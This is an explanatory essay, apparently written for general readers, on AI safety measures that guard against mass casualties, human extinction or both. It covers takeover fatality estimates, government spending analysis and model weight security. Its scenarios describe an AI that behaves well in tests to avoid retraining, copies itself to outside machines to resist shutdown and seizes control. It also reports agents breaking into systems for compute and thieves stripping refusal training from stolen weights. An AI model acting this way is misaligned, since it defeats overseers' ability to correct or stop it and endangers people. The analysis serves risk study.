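# AI safety measures that guard against both mass casualties and human extinction

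## What are the two goals, and how can AI safety work be sorted between them?

AI safety is research, engineering and policy work meant to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Much of it responds to one of two fears: people may use AI to kill large numbers of other people, or AI systems may escape human control, after which humanity could lose control over its own future or die out. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), a guide for general readers, describes the same two dangers.

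Mass-casualty prevention means preventing events that kill or injure many people, whether or not humanity's survival is at stake. Extinction prevention means preventing the death of all humans. The goals overlap because extinction would also be the largest possible mass-casualty event, but someone pursuing one goal may spend the same budget differently from someone pursuing the other.

Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. Suppose four people want to start a plague but lack the training. They ask an AI model how to grow the pathogen and why their first batch failed. Over some months, the model gives them the kind of help they would have needed from an expert they could never have recruited, and they release the pathogen in an airport.

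Misalignment means an AI system pursuing aims its developers and users did not intend. Suppose a company uses its AI systems to design their successors, and the newest one ends training with an aim nobody chose. It behaves well in tests because it can tell that bad results would lead the company to retrain it, and the company gives it more and more of the work. By the time anyone tries to switch it off, it has copied itself onto machines outside the company and gathered money and helpers, so the attempt fails.

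That story ends in a takeover, in which AI systems gain decisive control over human affairs against human wishes, whether or not everyone dies. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, explained the idea in a series of lectures in Toronto that November. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he described AI systems that pursue goals and "call the shots" on Earth as humans do today. Anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He put the chance of this happening within three years at about 50% if development goes on as fast as possible.

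### Severity and cause

Misuse and misalignment are causes of harm, while mass death and extinction are degrees of severity. Either cause can lead to either degree, so the distinction between misuse and misalignment does not match the one between mass death and extinction.

Experts mostly sort AI risks by cause. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) groups pathways to harm that similar countermeasures can address into four categories: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks (harms for which no single person or system is at fault). It concentrates on misuse and misalignment because ordinary testing already makes severe harm from mistakes very unlikely, and structural risks often each need a separate remedy. The International AI Safety Report, which IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* summarizes, also sorts by cause: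 malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks. Some laws instead sort by severity, using a casualty threshold: the number of deaths or injuries, or the amount of damage, at which the law treats an AI harm as catastrophic.

Public estimates of the danger are often vague about severity. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). In the same week, Paul Christiano wrote of permanently losing control of superintelligence (AI that far surpasses humans at practically everything), after which "most people could die." Two months later he estimated a chance of perhaps 20% that, within a year, misalignment would leave a given listener "dead or enslaved" or caught in the collateral damage (Wilkins, 2026,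 *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*). He told Patel (2026), in the interview *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of takeover within a year was more like 10% than 1%. Misaligned AI that hurts people without taking over would account for some of the difference, but he offered both numbers loosely, so the gap between them is imprecise.

Surveys have the same problem. The organizers of a February 2026 summit on existential risk asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment" before 2100. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* reports a median of 25% and a mean of 34% among the 59 who agreed to share their answers. One respondent put extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility, so most of that person's estimate was for something other than death. The figures probably run high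 because the respondents had already chosen to work on such risks.

With severity and cause pulled apart, there are four kinds of event to think about.

| Cause | Many die, humanity survives | Everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Terrorists use a model to make a pathogen. It kills a million people before vaccines and quarantine stop it. | A group that wants humanity gone uses AI to design several pathogens and release them together, or orders a superintelligent system to finish off the survivors. |
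| Misalignment | An AI agent (a system that acts on its own over many steps) breaks into a hospital network to get more computing power for its task. Equipment fails and hundreds of patients die. | A superintelligent system takes over and, indifferent to people, expands its industry until Earth can no longer support human life. |

The hospital case is the least familiar of the four and the closest to events that have already happened. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Christiano discussed the incident in Toronto (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). A similar intrusion into a system that keeps patients alive could kill people even if the agents weren't seeking world power.

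Misuse that ends humanity is the hardest cell to fill with a convincing scenario. An article in Scientific American hypothesizes that humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for AI to wipe them out with any tools it might have. This is a strong argument when the threat is a single pathogen, because a virus does not search for the people it missed, and somebody on a remote island or in a sealed shelter will probably outlast it. The argument is weaker if the murderers have a very capable AI system that follows orders, because the system could search for survivors. Such misuse needs a system about as powerful as the one in the takeover story, so it belongs to a later and more dangerous stage of the technology than the airport plague does.

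Some outcomes fit none of the cells. A dictator could misuse obedient AI to make his rule permanent. This might kill relatively few people, yet it could still count as an existential catastrophe, which means extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A takeover that left everyone alive would also count as one.

### Minimizing deaths or protecting the future

In *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks*, an essay for the large grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the philosopher Nick Beckstead (2015) compares two rules for choosing what to work on. Under "minimize expected deaths", a funder prefers whatever most reduces the probability of an event multiplied by the average number of deaths if it happens. A 1% chance of losing ten million people counts as 100,000 expected deaths. Under "maximize long-term potential",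 a funder prefers whatever best protects the long-run course of civilization, including all the people who might live later.

Extinction would kill about eight billion people, so under the rule about deaths it differs from other disasters only in scale. It would also prevent every later generation from existing and leave nobody to rebuild, which makes it seem different in kind under the rule about potential.

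Beckstead then separates two levels of event. A level 1 event kills hundreds of millions of people, as an extreme pandemic might. A level 2 event kills everybody. One school of thought held that anyone who wants to protect humanity's potential should work almost exclusively on level 2, because humanity would recover from anything less and the loss would make little difference over a long enough span. Beckstead associates this view with the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California and many effective altruists concerned with the very long term. He agrees that the long-run future is overwhelmingly important but rejects their conclusion, and calls his own position "dual focus."

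If *p*₁ is the probability of a level 1 event, *p*₂ that of a level 2 event, and *r* the probability that civilization never fully recovers from level 1, then the long-run danger is *p*₁ × *r* from level 1 and *p*₂ from level 2. If level 1 events are fifty times as likely as extinction, an *r* of only 2% makes the two dangers equal. Beckstead gives no such figures, but he guesses that the two dangers are roughly similar in size for pandemics, nuclear war and most other hazards, because *p*₁ is so much larger than *p*₂.

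The argument depends mostly on *r*, which he admits is highly uncertain. He takes it seriously partly because historians disagree about what caused the scientific and social progress of the last few centuries, which has no parallel. David Christian told him that some form of industrialization was bound to come once a species could pass on knowledge at scale, while Joel Mokyr thought it depended on an unusual scientific culture in Europe. There is also no useful precedent for a shock of this size. The Black Death killed between 17% and 45% of the world's population, but it came before the rapid progress began. The 1918 influenza and the two world wars each killed about 5% or less.

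Beckstead also describes ways the damage could last. Research might stall for decades, during which another disaster could strike, or authoritarian states might become dominant. He thinks less able scientists working under an authoritarian regime in a violent world would be significantly more likely to build a misaligned superintelligence than highly capable scientists in open societies. If he is right, preventing a mass-casualty event today also helps prevent an AI takeover later, even if the two share no technology. He considers whether a disaster short of extinction might shock people into preparing for a worse one, but judges this effect too weak to offset the harm, since societies tend to prepare for a repeat of the disaster they have just had.

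AI is the exception because Beckstead considers it the most plausible area in which outright extinction "may be comparably likely" to a lesser catastrophe. That removes the factor of fifty from the multiplication above. With *p*₁ and *p*₂ about equal, level 1 matters as much as level 2 only if civilization would almost never recover, and Beckstead thinks recovery is significantly more likely than not. So the essay makes a good case for a dual focus in work on pandemics and a much weaker case in work on AI, unless deliberate misuse turns out to be far more probable than a lethal takeover. In 2015 he thought that was arguable, and called it the most debatable of his comparisons.

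In a passage that Beckstead quotes, Luke Muehlhauser, a former executive director of MIRI, explains why AI should be treated separately. He points out that people in shelters with stocks of food and medicine could survive nuclear war or a supervirus, but a superintelligence could find them and go after them. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a more recent MIRI publication, states that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, the expected outcome is human extinction.

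### How many people would die in a takeover?

Several people who are seriously concerned about the risk doubt that every AI takeover would kill everyone. If they are right, preventing takeover and preventing extinction are somewhat different goals.

The most detailed published estimate is in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research. He guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about 50% of people then alive would die on average, and the chance of literal extinction within 300 years would be about 25%. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, but the notes are still useful because he breaks the total into parts that a critic can dispute one at a time.

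The largest part of the extinction risk comes from industrial expansion. AIs with complete power might build factories and power plants at a pace that boils the oceans or strips the biosphere, killing humans as a by-product. Greenblatt doubts that this would kill everyone, mainly because sparing humans would require so little of the AIs. It might delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. An AI that cared about people even that little would therefore keep them alive, perhaps in shelters on a ruined planet. He thinks such slight concern is about 85% likely, whether it comes from the AI's own preferences or from another party it trades with. After allowing for AIs that are impatient, irrational or racing each other, he estimates a 15% chance of extinction by this route.

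An AI might also actively want people dead, or want to alter them in ways that amount to death, and he gives that a 4% chance of causing extinction. Killing people might also help an AI win a struggle for power. Weaker systems have more reason to do it, since they cannot be sure of holding power while billions of opponents remain, and failed attempts could also kill many people. If the expansion has not already ended humanity, he expects the struggle for power to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone.

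Together these give roughly a 25% chance that everyone dies. In the other 75% of cases about 35% of people die, which adds 26 percentage points to the expected toll and brings it to about half the world's population, or some four billion deaths per takeover. About half of those expected deaths fall in futures where humanity survives. Someone who cared only about mass casualties, and not about later generations, would still have strong reason to prevent takeover. On these numbers, three in four takeovers would not matter to someone who cared only about literal extinction, which is why many people who speak of extinction risk also count permanent loss of control.

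Nate Soares of MIRI argues the opposing case in *But why would the AI kill us?* He says an AI with no concern for humans would have several reasons to get rid of them. It could use the energy in the biosphere, and if it enclosed the sun to collect more, Earth would freeze. People who had built one superintelligence could also build another, which might become a rival. Soares compares humans to horses, whose numbers collapsed after the car arrived and which survive because some humans like them. He argues that getting an AI to like humans even slightly is almost as hard as solving alignment entirely.

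Christiano replied to Soares in the comments that billions of deaths in a takeover were "more like a 50% than a 99% chance," and complained that Soares had skipped the crucial question of whether an AI would care about people a tiny amount. He pointed out that humans spend far more than a trillionth of their income on wildlife, and on respecting gods they do not believe in. He thought the most likely reason for humanity to die was a war between AI systems, in which one that stopped to protect people would lose ground to one that did not. Soares replied that he does not expect such drawn-out fights. He also conceded that his post covered only an AI wholly indifferent to people, and that it takes a separate argument to show that AIs would be so indifferent.

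The two camps largely agree on what an indifferent AI would do but disagree on how likely indifference is. No experiment has settled that question for systems far beyond human ability, and the estimated chance of extinction depends heavily on it. One reader of the Redwood Research notes accepted the structure of the argument but put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10–15%. Using that figure instead of Greenblatt's 85% makes extinction the probable result of a takeover.

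Commenters on another copy of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* raised two more objections. One said that a slight preference usually has no effect on what someone chooses. A shopper who likes peaches much more than apples does not spend 1% of the fruit budget on apples; he just buys peaches. Greenblatt replied that he meant being willing to give up a little, as when people decline to exterminate a harmless neighbor for a trivial gain. The other objection, which seems stronger, is that human coups are often fairly bloodless because the plotters want a population to rule, whereas an AI would need no subjects. Greenblatt answered that an AI gathering power gradually has little to gain from a massacre that would alert everyone else. That may be right for a patient AI in a strong position, but it is less reassuring about a hurried one in a weak position.

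He does not think this should change what people do, because humanity would lose control of its future either way. That reasoning holds for people whose aim is to stop takeover itself. But the death toll matters when comparing the two goals, because it determines how much of the harm from takeover would show up in a count of casualties.

### A test for each measure

To see whether a safety measure serves one goal or both, write each threat as a chain of steps, find the step the measure breaks, and ask whether the other threat's chain contains that step. The chain for misuse runs roughly like this:

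1. Somebody wants to kill a large number of people.
2. They get access to a capable model. They may sign up for a public service, use an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) or steal a private one. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever holds a copy can run or alter the model.
3. The model gives them real help, either because it has no safeguards or because they have found a way past them.
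4. They turn the help into a working weapon, which takes materials, equipment and some skill.
5. They use the weapon, and public defenses fail to contain the damage.

The chain for takeover starts in a different place:

1. A developer trains a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. This takes a great deal of compute, the computing power needed to train or run a model, which engineers count in operations or in chips. Laws often define frontier models by it.
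2. The model comes out of training with aims that nobody intended.
3. Tests and monitoring miss the problem, or the developer sees warning signs and carries on.
4. The developer puts the model to work. This can happen entirely through internal deployment, a developer's own use of a model inside the company, before or without public release.
5. The system gains the means to resist control, such as copies on outside machines, money, weapons or human helpers.
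6. Attempts to stop it fail. People may die during the struggle, some time afterward, or not at all.

A rule that makes suppliers of genetic material check who is ordering it breaks the misuse chain at the fourth step, making the weapon. The takeover chain has a matching step only if the AI needs a pathogen and has to buy the ingredients from a supplier that follows the rule. Redwood Research's notes mention a pandemic as something a rogue AI might find useful, so the two chains overlap, but only in some takeover scenarios.

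Blocking a step that both chains share also may not protect equally against both. A barrier that stops four amateurs may hardly delay a system that can plan like a thousand experts, so each measure needs to be tested against both threats. A measure could even block a step in one chain while making a step in the other easier. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current techniques for making AI do what people want plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because some people will want it to do terrible things.

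## Does the threat of extinction change how much a government should spend?

Beckstead's two rules give different reasons for preventing a catastrophe, but a government may not need to choose between them. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, and Elliott Thornley, then a philosopher at Oxford, argue that the danger to people now alive is enough to justify spending far more on prevention than the United States has. Their argument relies on cost-benefit analysis, which US agencies already use to judge whether a safety rule is worth its cost, and does not depend on whether future generations matter.

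### The calculation

US agencies put a money value on small reductions in the risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. They estimate it by asking people what they would pay, or by looking at what people spend on smoke alarms and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

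The next input is the risk of a global catastrophe, which Shulman and Thornley define as an event that kills at least five billion people. They take most of their probabilities from Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics, and the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5%. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%. The chance of at least one is therefore 17% over the century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Since five billion people are at least five-ninths of the world's population, an American has about a 1% chance of dying this way within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

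Against this risk they propose a package of measures, including prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit then follows in three steps:

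1. Each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
2. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. The benefit arrives later than the cost, so they discount it by 7% a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion.

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive in 2025. Those years are worth about $517 billion, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even if benefits to people born later are ignored. Shulman and Thornley chose cautious inputs for this estimate and also give figures they find more reasonable.

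| Input or result | Cautious | More reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in the chance of catastrophe | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Value of a statistical life | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Yearly discount rate | 7% | 3% |
| Benefit | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |
| Cost | $400 billion | $400 billion |
| Benefit divided by cost | 1.6 | 20 |

The benefit depends most on how much the package cuts the chance of catastrophe. Moving from the cautious figure to the higher one multiplies the benefit by five, while the changes in the value of life and the discount rate multiply it by about 1.7 and 1.5. This input also has the least evidence behind it. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a vast set of worlds that fit what we know, and judge that the package would prevent a global catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. With the other cautious inputs unchanged, the package breaks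 even if it cuts the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. Someone who thinks the risk is a tenth of Shulman and Thornley's estimate would need to believe that the package removes about a third of that smaller risk for it to break even.

The calculation assumes that every AI catastrophe covered by Ord's 10% estimate would kill at least five billion people, but the estimate includes takeovers that people survive. This matters little, because Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about half of humanity, only slightly below the five-ninths used in the calculation. The risk estimate for the decade may be far too low, since Christiano now puts the risk of takeover within a single year nearer 10% than 1%.

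AI makes up more than half of the estimated risk but only about $10 billion of the cost. At the cautious values, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. Most of the other money goes to pandemic measures, for which Shulman and Thornley have a much firmer argument. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the pandemic measures cost. Preventing another pandemic like COVID-19 therefore justifies the most expensive part of the package without any forecast of an unprecedented event.

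There is no such record for AI, so economists have had to model whether spending would work. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. He assumes that spending can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Even with these limits and no weight on future generations, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. When he varied the inputs across ten million simulations, the best level averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of them because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

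*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, reports that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its annual consumption to avoid existential risk, even if the risk is as low as the AI researcher Yann LeCun believes. This is a good reason to look for effective measures, but it does not show that any exist.

### Why not argue from future generations?

Longtermists are especially concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well. Their best-known argument is that extinction would be an overwhelming moral loss because it would prevent an enormous number of good lives. Shulman and Thornley think governments can't use this argument because it "overshoots". If the loss is that large, even a tiny reduction in the risk justifies almost any sacrifice today. A government that followed the argument might pay scientists large salaries to stay away from slightly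 risky research, or maintain underground colonies permanently cut off from everyone else. To pay for this, it would raise taxes and cut medical care, and voters would remove it from office.

Shulman and Thornley do allow concern about the future to count in cost-benefit analysis in one way. The law professors Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein argue that such analysis should include what citizens would pay to uphold their moral commitments, which Shulman and Thornley call altruistic willingness to pay. A Justice Department rule on disability access offers a precedent, since it took account of what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year to improve humanity's long-term prospects, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on that.

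On this view, longtermists may try to persuade citizens to pay more, but should not lobby the government to spend more than citizens are willing to pay. There may be room for persuasion. In one survey, 23% of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction, and the share rose to 50% when respondents were prompted to consider long-term consequences.

### Refuges and other measures that divide the goals

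The standard example of a measure that is justified only if future lives count is a refuge, a well-stocked shelter where a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild civilization. Suppose a refuge would keep 10,000 Americans alive through any global catastrophe. If the risk of such a catastrophe is 1% per decade, the refuge would save about 100 lives per decade in expectation, worth some $700 million before discounting. The present lives saved would not justify a higher cost. But those 10,000 survivors might prevent human extinction, so someone who values future generations would pay far more.

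Some refuges protect everyone who already lives there. If an island country can close its borders and feed itself, preparing for a pandemic protects its whole population, and also preserves humanity if everyone else dies. At Ord's estimated risk of 3% a century, an island of five million people that could reliably keep out an engineered pandemic would save an expected total of about 8,000 of its citizens over a decade. Preparations on that scale could easily pass a test that counts only present lives. Neither kind of refuge offers much protection against a hostile superintelligence, so the example shows a difference between the two goals mainly for pandemics and nuclear war.

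Preventing nuclear war is also a good way to save living people but a weaker way to prevent extinction. Ord gives full-scale nuclear war a 5% chance this century but puts the chance of a nuclear existential catastrophe at only 0.1%. A world devastated by nuclear war would still be more vulnerable to later threats. A longtermist government with the same budget would probably move money from nuclear measures to AI and pandemics.

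A government that gave extra weight to preventing extinction would also pay for AI and pandemic measures too expensive to pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley expect these extra measures to achieve little, because the most effective measures would already have funding and each new measure has less risk left to remove. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects a thousand people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, for a combined risk of 1%. Safer research that halves the chance of an outbreak lowers the combined risk by half a percentage point if it comes first, but by only a quarter of a point if a monitoring network has already halved the chance that an outbreak becomes a catastrophe.

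### Ord's reply

Ord agrees that concern for people now alive supports substantial spending, but he doubts that it justifies as much as Shulman and Thornley claim. He argues that a government should judge each part of the package separately. If the benefits of the average part barely exceed its costs, the weaker parts probably aren't worth funding, and the government should choose a smaller package. That would widen the gap between the spending justified by present lives alone and the spending justified when future generations are also counted.

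Ord also points out that the result is specific to the United States. Britain has about a fifth as many people and, by his estimate, values a life at about a fifth as much, so the benefit to Britain would be some 25 times smaller. The cautious ratio of 1.6 would then fall far below one, and even the ratio of 20 would fall to 0.8. Thornley answered that the headline figures were deliberately cautious and that smaller countries could share the cost. Ord replied that international agreements are notoriously hard to reach, even when every country would benefit.

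The objection about averages is a good one against the package as a whole. It is weaker against the AI part, which costs so little that even a very small effect would justify it. Britain could make a similar case for a modest program of its own.

Ord also rejects the charge of overshooting. Someone can care equally about people in every century and still think there are limits to what a government may demand of the living. In *The Precipice* he advised raising world spending on existential risk at least a hundredfold, which would still be less than about 0.1% of world output, with 1% as a possible longer-term target. The $400 billion package is roughly 0.2% of US output a year, so Ord and the cost-benefit analysts are asking for similar shares of output. Thornley said the criticism applied only to the best-known longtermist argument, and that the more moderate ones do not specify how much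 risk reduction a government must get for a billion dollars. That seems fair, but it means overshooting is a problem with one argument rather than with longtermists' actual proposals.

### Does existential risk come first?

A government may have good reason to spend more on existential risk even if that isn't the best use of the money. A measure can save lives for less than road safety spending does and still cost more per life than a good charity. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2021 that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. Counting deaths prevented worldwide, Shulman and Thornley's package costs up to $80,000 per life if it cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points, and up to $16,000 if it cuts the risk by 0.5. A donor who cared only about people now alive should therefore buy bed nets instead.

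Some effective altruists have concluded from comparisons like this that prioritizing existential risk may require caring about future people. The answer is less clear for AI alone. The $10 billion for AI would match bed nets in expected lives saved per dollar if it lowered the chance of five billion deaths by 0.04 percentage points. A reduction that large is possible, but nobody has measured it, and later billions would probably achieve less than the first.

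*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) argues that future people add less to the value of reducing existential risk than longtermists often suppose. The first mistake is to overlook that the risk recurs every century. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated that Earth could hold 10¹⁶ future lives, so cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. But humanity would have to survive ten million more centuries for all those people to exist. Even a 1-in-100-million chance of lasting that long requires a risk of about two in a million per century, while many longtermists put this century's risk at 15% to 20%.

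A second mistake is to ignore other extinction risks when estimating the benefit of reducing one. If the total risk is 20% per century, humanity can expect only about four more centuries, and preventing one plague does not remove the other dangers. Thorstad reworked a study of a $250 billion biosecurity program whose most favorable model gave a cost of $5 or less per year of life saved. Including the other risks raised the cost to between $50 and $200. Assuming that the program lowers risk only in the present century raised it to between $250 and $1,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities.

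Third, the future population may be small. Demographers project that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman.

None of this weakens the calculation for the United States, which covers ten years and rests mostly on people already alive. It even helps Shulman and Thornley, because it narrows the gap between their policy and a longtermist one. If 25 billion people are still to come, counting them makes extinction about four times as bad, rather than millions of times. Jones found that counting one future generation the size of the present one raised the best level of spending on AI risk from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP, a large but limited increase. Thorstad's argument would fail if, as Ord believes, the danger will soon fall and stay very low, because humanity could then expect an extremely long future.

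A more awkward challenge comes from counting only people who already exist, as Bostrom (2026) does in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He assumes that a well-behaved superintelligence would cure aging, and estimates that this would raise people's average remaining life from about 40 years to 1,400. Compared with never launching it, launching it immediately would raise their life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97%. If the gain were only 20 years, the threshold would be about 33%. Once he allows for safety research to lower the risk over time, waiting is often better, but usually for less than ten years.

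Shulman and Thornley count the deaths AI might cause but not the lives it might lengthen. Including those longer lives strengthens the case for alignment research, which makes a good outcome more likely, but weakens the case for delaying AI. A government that considered only its living citizens might therefore fund the research generously but refuse a fifty-year pause that would be well worth it for future generations.

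## Does protecting model weights from theft serve both goals?

Weight security means keeping anyone from copying a model's weights without permission. It could serve both goals because a copied model can be a step toward either mass casualties or human extinction, whether terrorists steal it or a misaligned system copies itself out.

### Why stolen weights matter

When people use a model through its developer's service, the developer can watch for dangerous requests, block them and close accounts. Some of these safeguards are separate from the weights. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, according to the blog ai.rud.is (2026), but Fable 5, the version for general use, has broader classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore have the more dangerous model too. Anthropic judged that Mythos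 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers with chemical and biological weapons.

Developers build other safeguards into the weights by training models to refuse dangerous requests. A thief can undo this by training the model further on examples of complying with such requests. The developer cannot monitor the stolen copy, fix its flaws or get it back.

Stealing a model is also far cheaper than building one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, cites a reported cost of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and puts the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief skips training, the most expensive step, but still needs powerful chips or the money to rent them.

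### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They listed 38 ways to get at model weights, including cracking passwords, bribing staff and breaking in with guns. They sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and described the security level (SL) a company would need to stop each class.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it requires |
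|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, regular software updates, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, logs of all sensitive activity, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, approval by several people for sensitive access, two independent layers of security |
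| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-sponsored hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, chips that protect the weights even during use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. Extra effort in one area does not make up for a gap in another, so a company with excellent encryption can still lose its weights through a bribed engineer or a forgotten copy. Some of the tools attackers use are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that RAND says can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

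The levels are based on expert judgment, and the experts agreed much more about the lowest levels than the highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND suspects that its estimates understate the threat, because many advanced attacks never become public. In 2024 it considered SL5 unachievable with existing technology.

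### Where the leading developers stand

Anthropic has published the most detailed record of its own security. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced that the company was applying a stricter standard, ASL-3, to its new model Claude Opus 4. The standard covers both safeguards against misuse and protection of the weights. Anthropic's earlier published plans included requiring several people to approve access to the weights and using fake weights as bait for intruders.

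In the same month, however, the company narrowed the standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders, rather than only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Sophisticated insiders are people who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights, which makes them the people best placed to steal a model. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders, so a company could meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

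A larger change followed in February 2026, with version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It recommends security roughly equal to SL4 across the industry once models can either help expert teams make weapons far deadlier than COVID-19 or automate the work of large research teams. Anthropic does not promise to reach SL4 on its own. It promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for the weapons threshold, and it promises to explore more ambitious security projects for the research threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the old policy, the company had committed to pause if it could not put the required protections in place in time. Anthropic now argues that some of those commitments make sense only if competitors match them, since a careful company that stopped alone could fall behind.

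By late 2026 the leading companies still could not reliably keep out a determined state. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a Financial Times report, citing two unnamed people, that both companies were at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that neither fully met SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But Anthropic had already acknowledged in its August risk report that its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders, or state attackers using chains of previously unknown software flaws, and that no frontier developer met that bar. Faisal cites no similar admission from OpenAI.

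Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, shows how tight the schedule is. The company thinks AI systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, and its policy recommends SL4 once they can. But its target date for broadly improving security is July 2027. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype to measure how much such a setup would reduce productivity, though it had not focused on the accompanying physical security. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

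Work on the highest security level has also started outside the companies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out a first version of requirements for AI data centers. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, the SL5 Task Force is building prototypes, and the Intelligence Security Lab is developing highly secure computing clusters. A written standard will still need someone to enforce it. RAND studied enforcement in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries and found that it needs capable institutions, clear requirements, independent checks and penalties. Anthropic's roadmap supplies some requirements, but the company itself judges whether it has met them.

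### Four ways the weights could lead to disaster

**A terrorist group steals the weights.** SL3 should stop most such attempts, which would break the misuse chain at the step where attackers get access to a model. But the group could also use public services or open-weight models, so weight security prevents an attack only if those offer much less help than the stolen model would.

The group may not have to steal the weights itself, either. Criminals could steal and sell them, or someone could post them online, and a terrorist would then need no hacking skill to get them. RAND counts at least one case in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

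**If a state tries to steal the weights**, the company needs SL4 security, or SL5 if the state makes the theft a top priority. Most governments would want the model for their armies and economies rather than to start a plague, but they could still cause mass deaths in a war or lose the stolen copy to someone more dangerous. *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes a state using a frontier model to establish a stable totalitarian regime, which would count as an existential catastrophe.

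Theft by a state can also make a takeover more likely. The thief becomes a second developer, perhaps with weaker testing, and can use the model to build more powerful ones. The original company loses some of its lead, which leaves it less time to spend on safety. How much this matters depends on how careful the thief is. Anthropic's policy says companies bound by a credible safety regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights.

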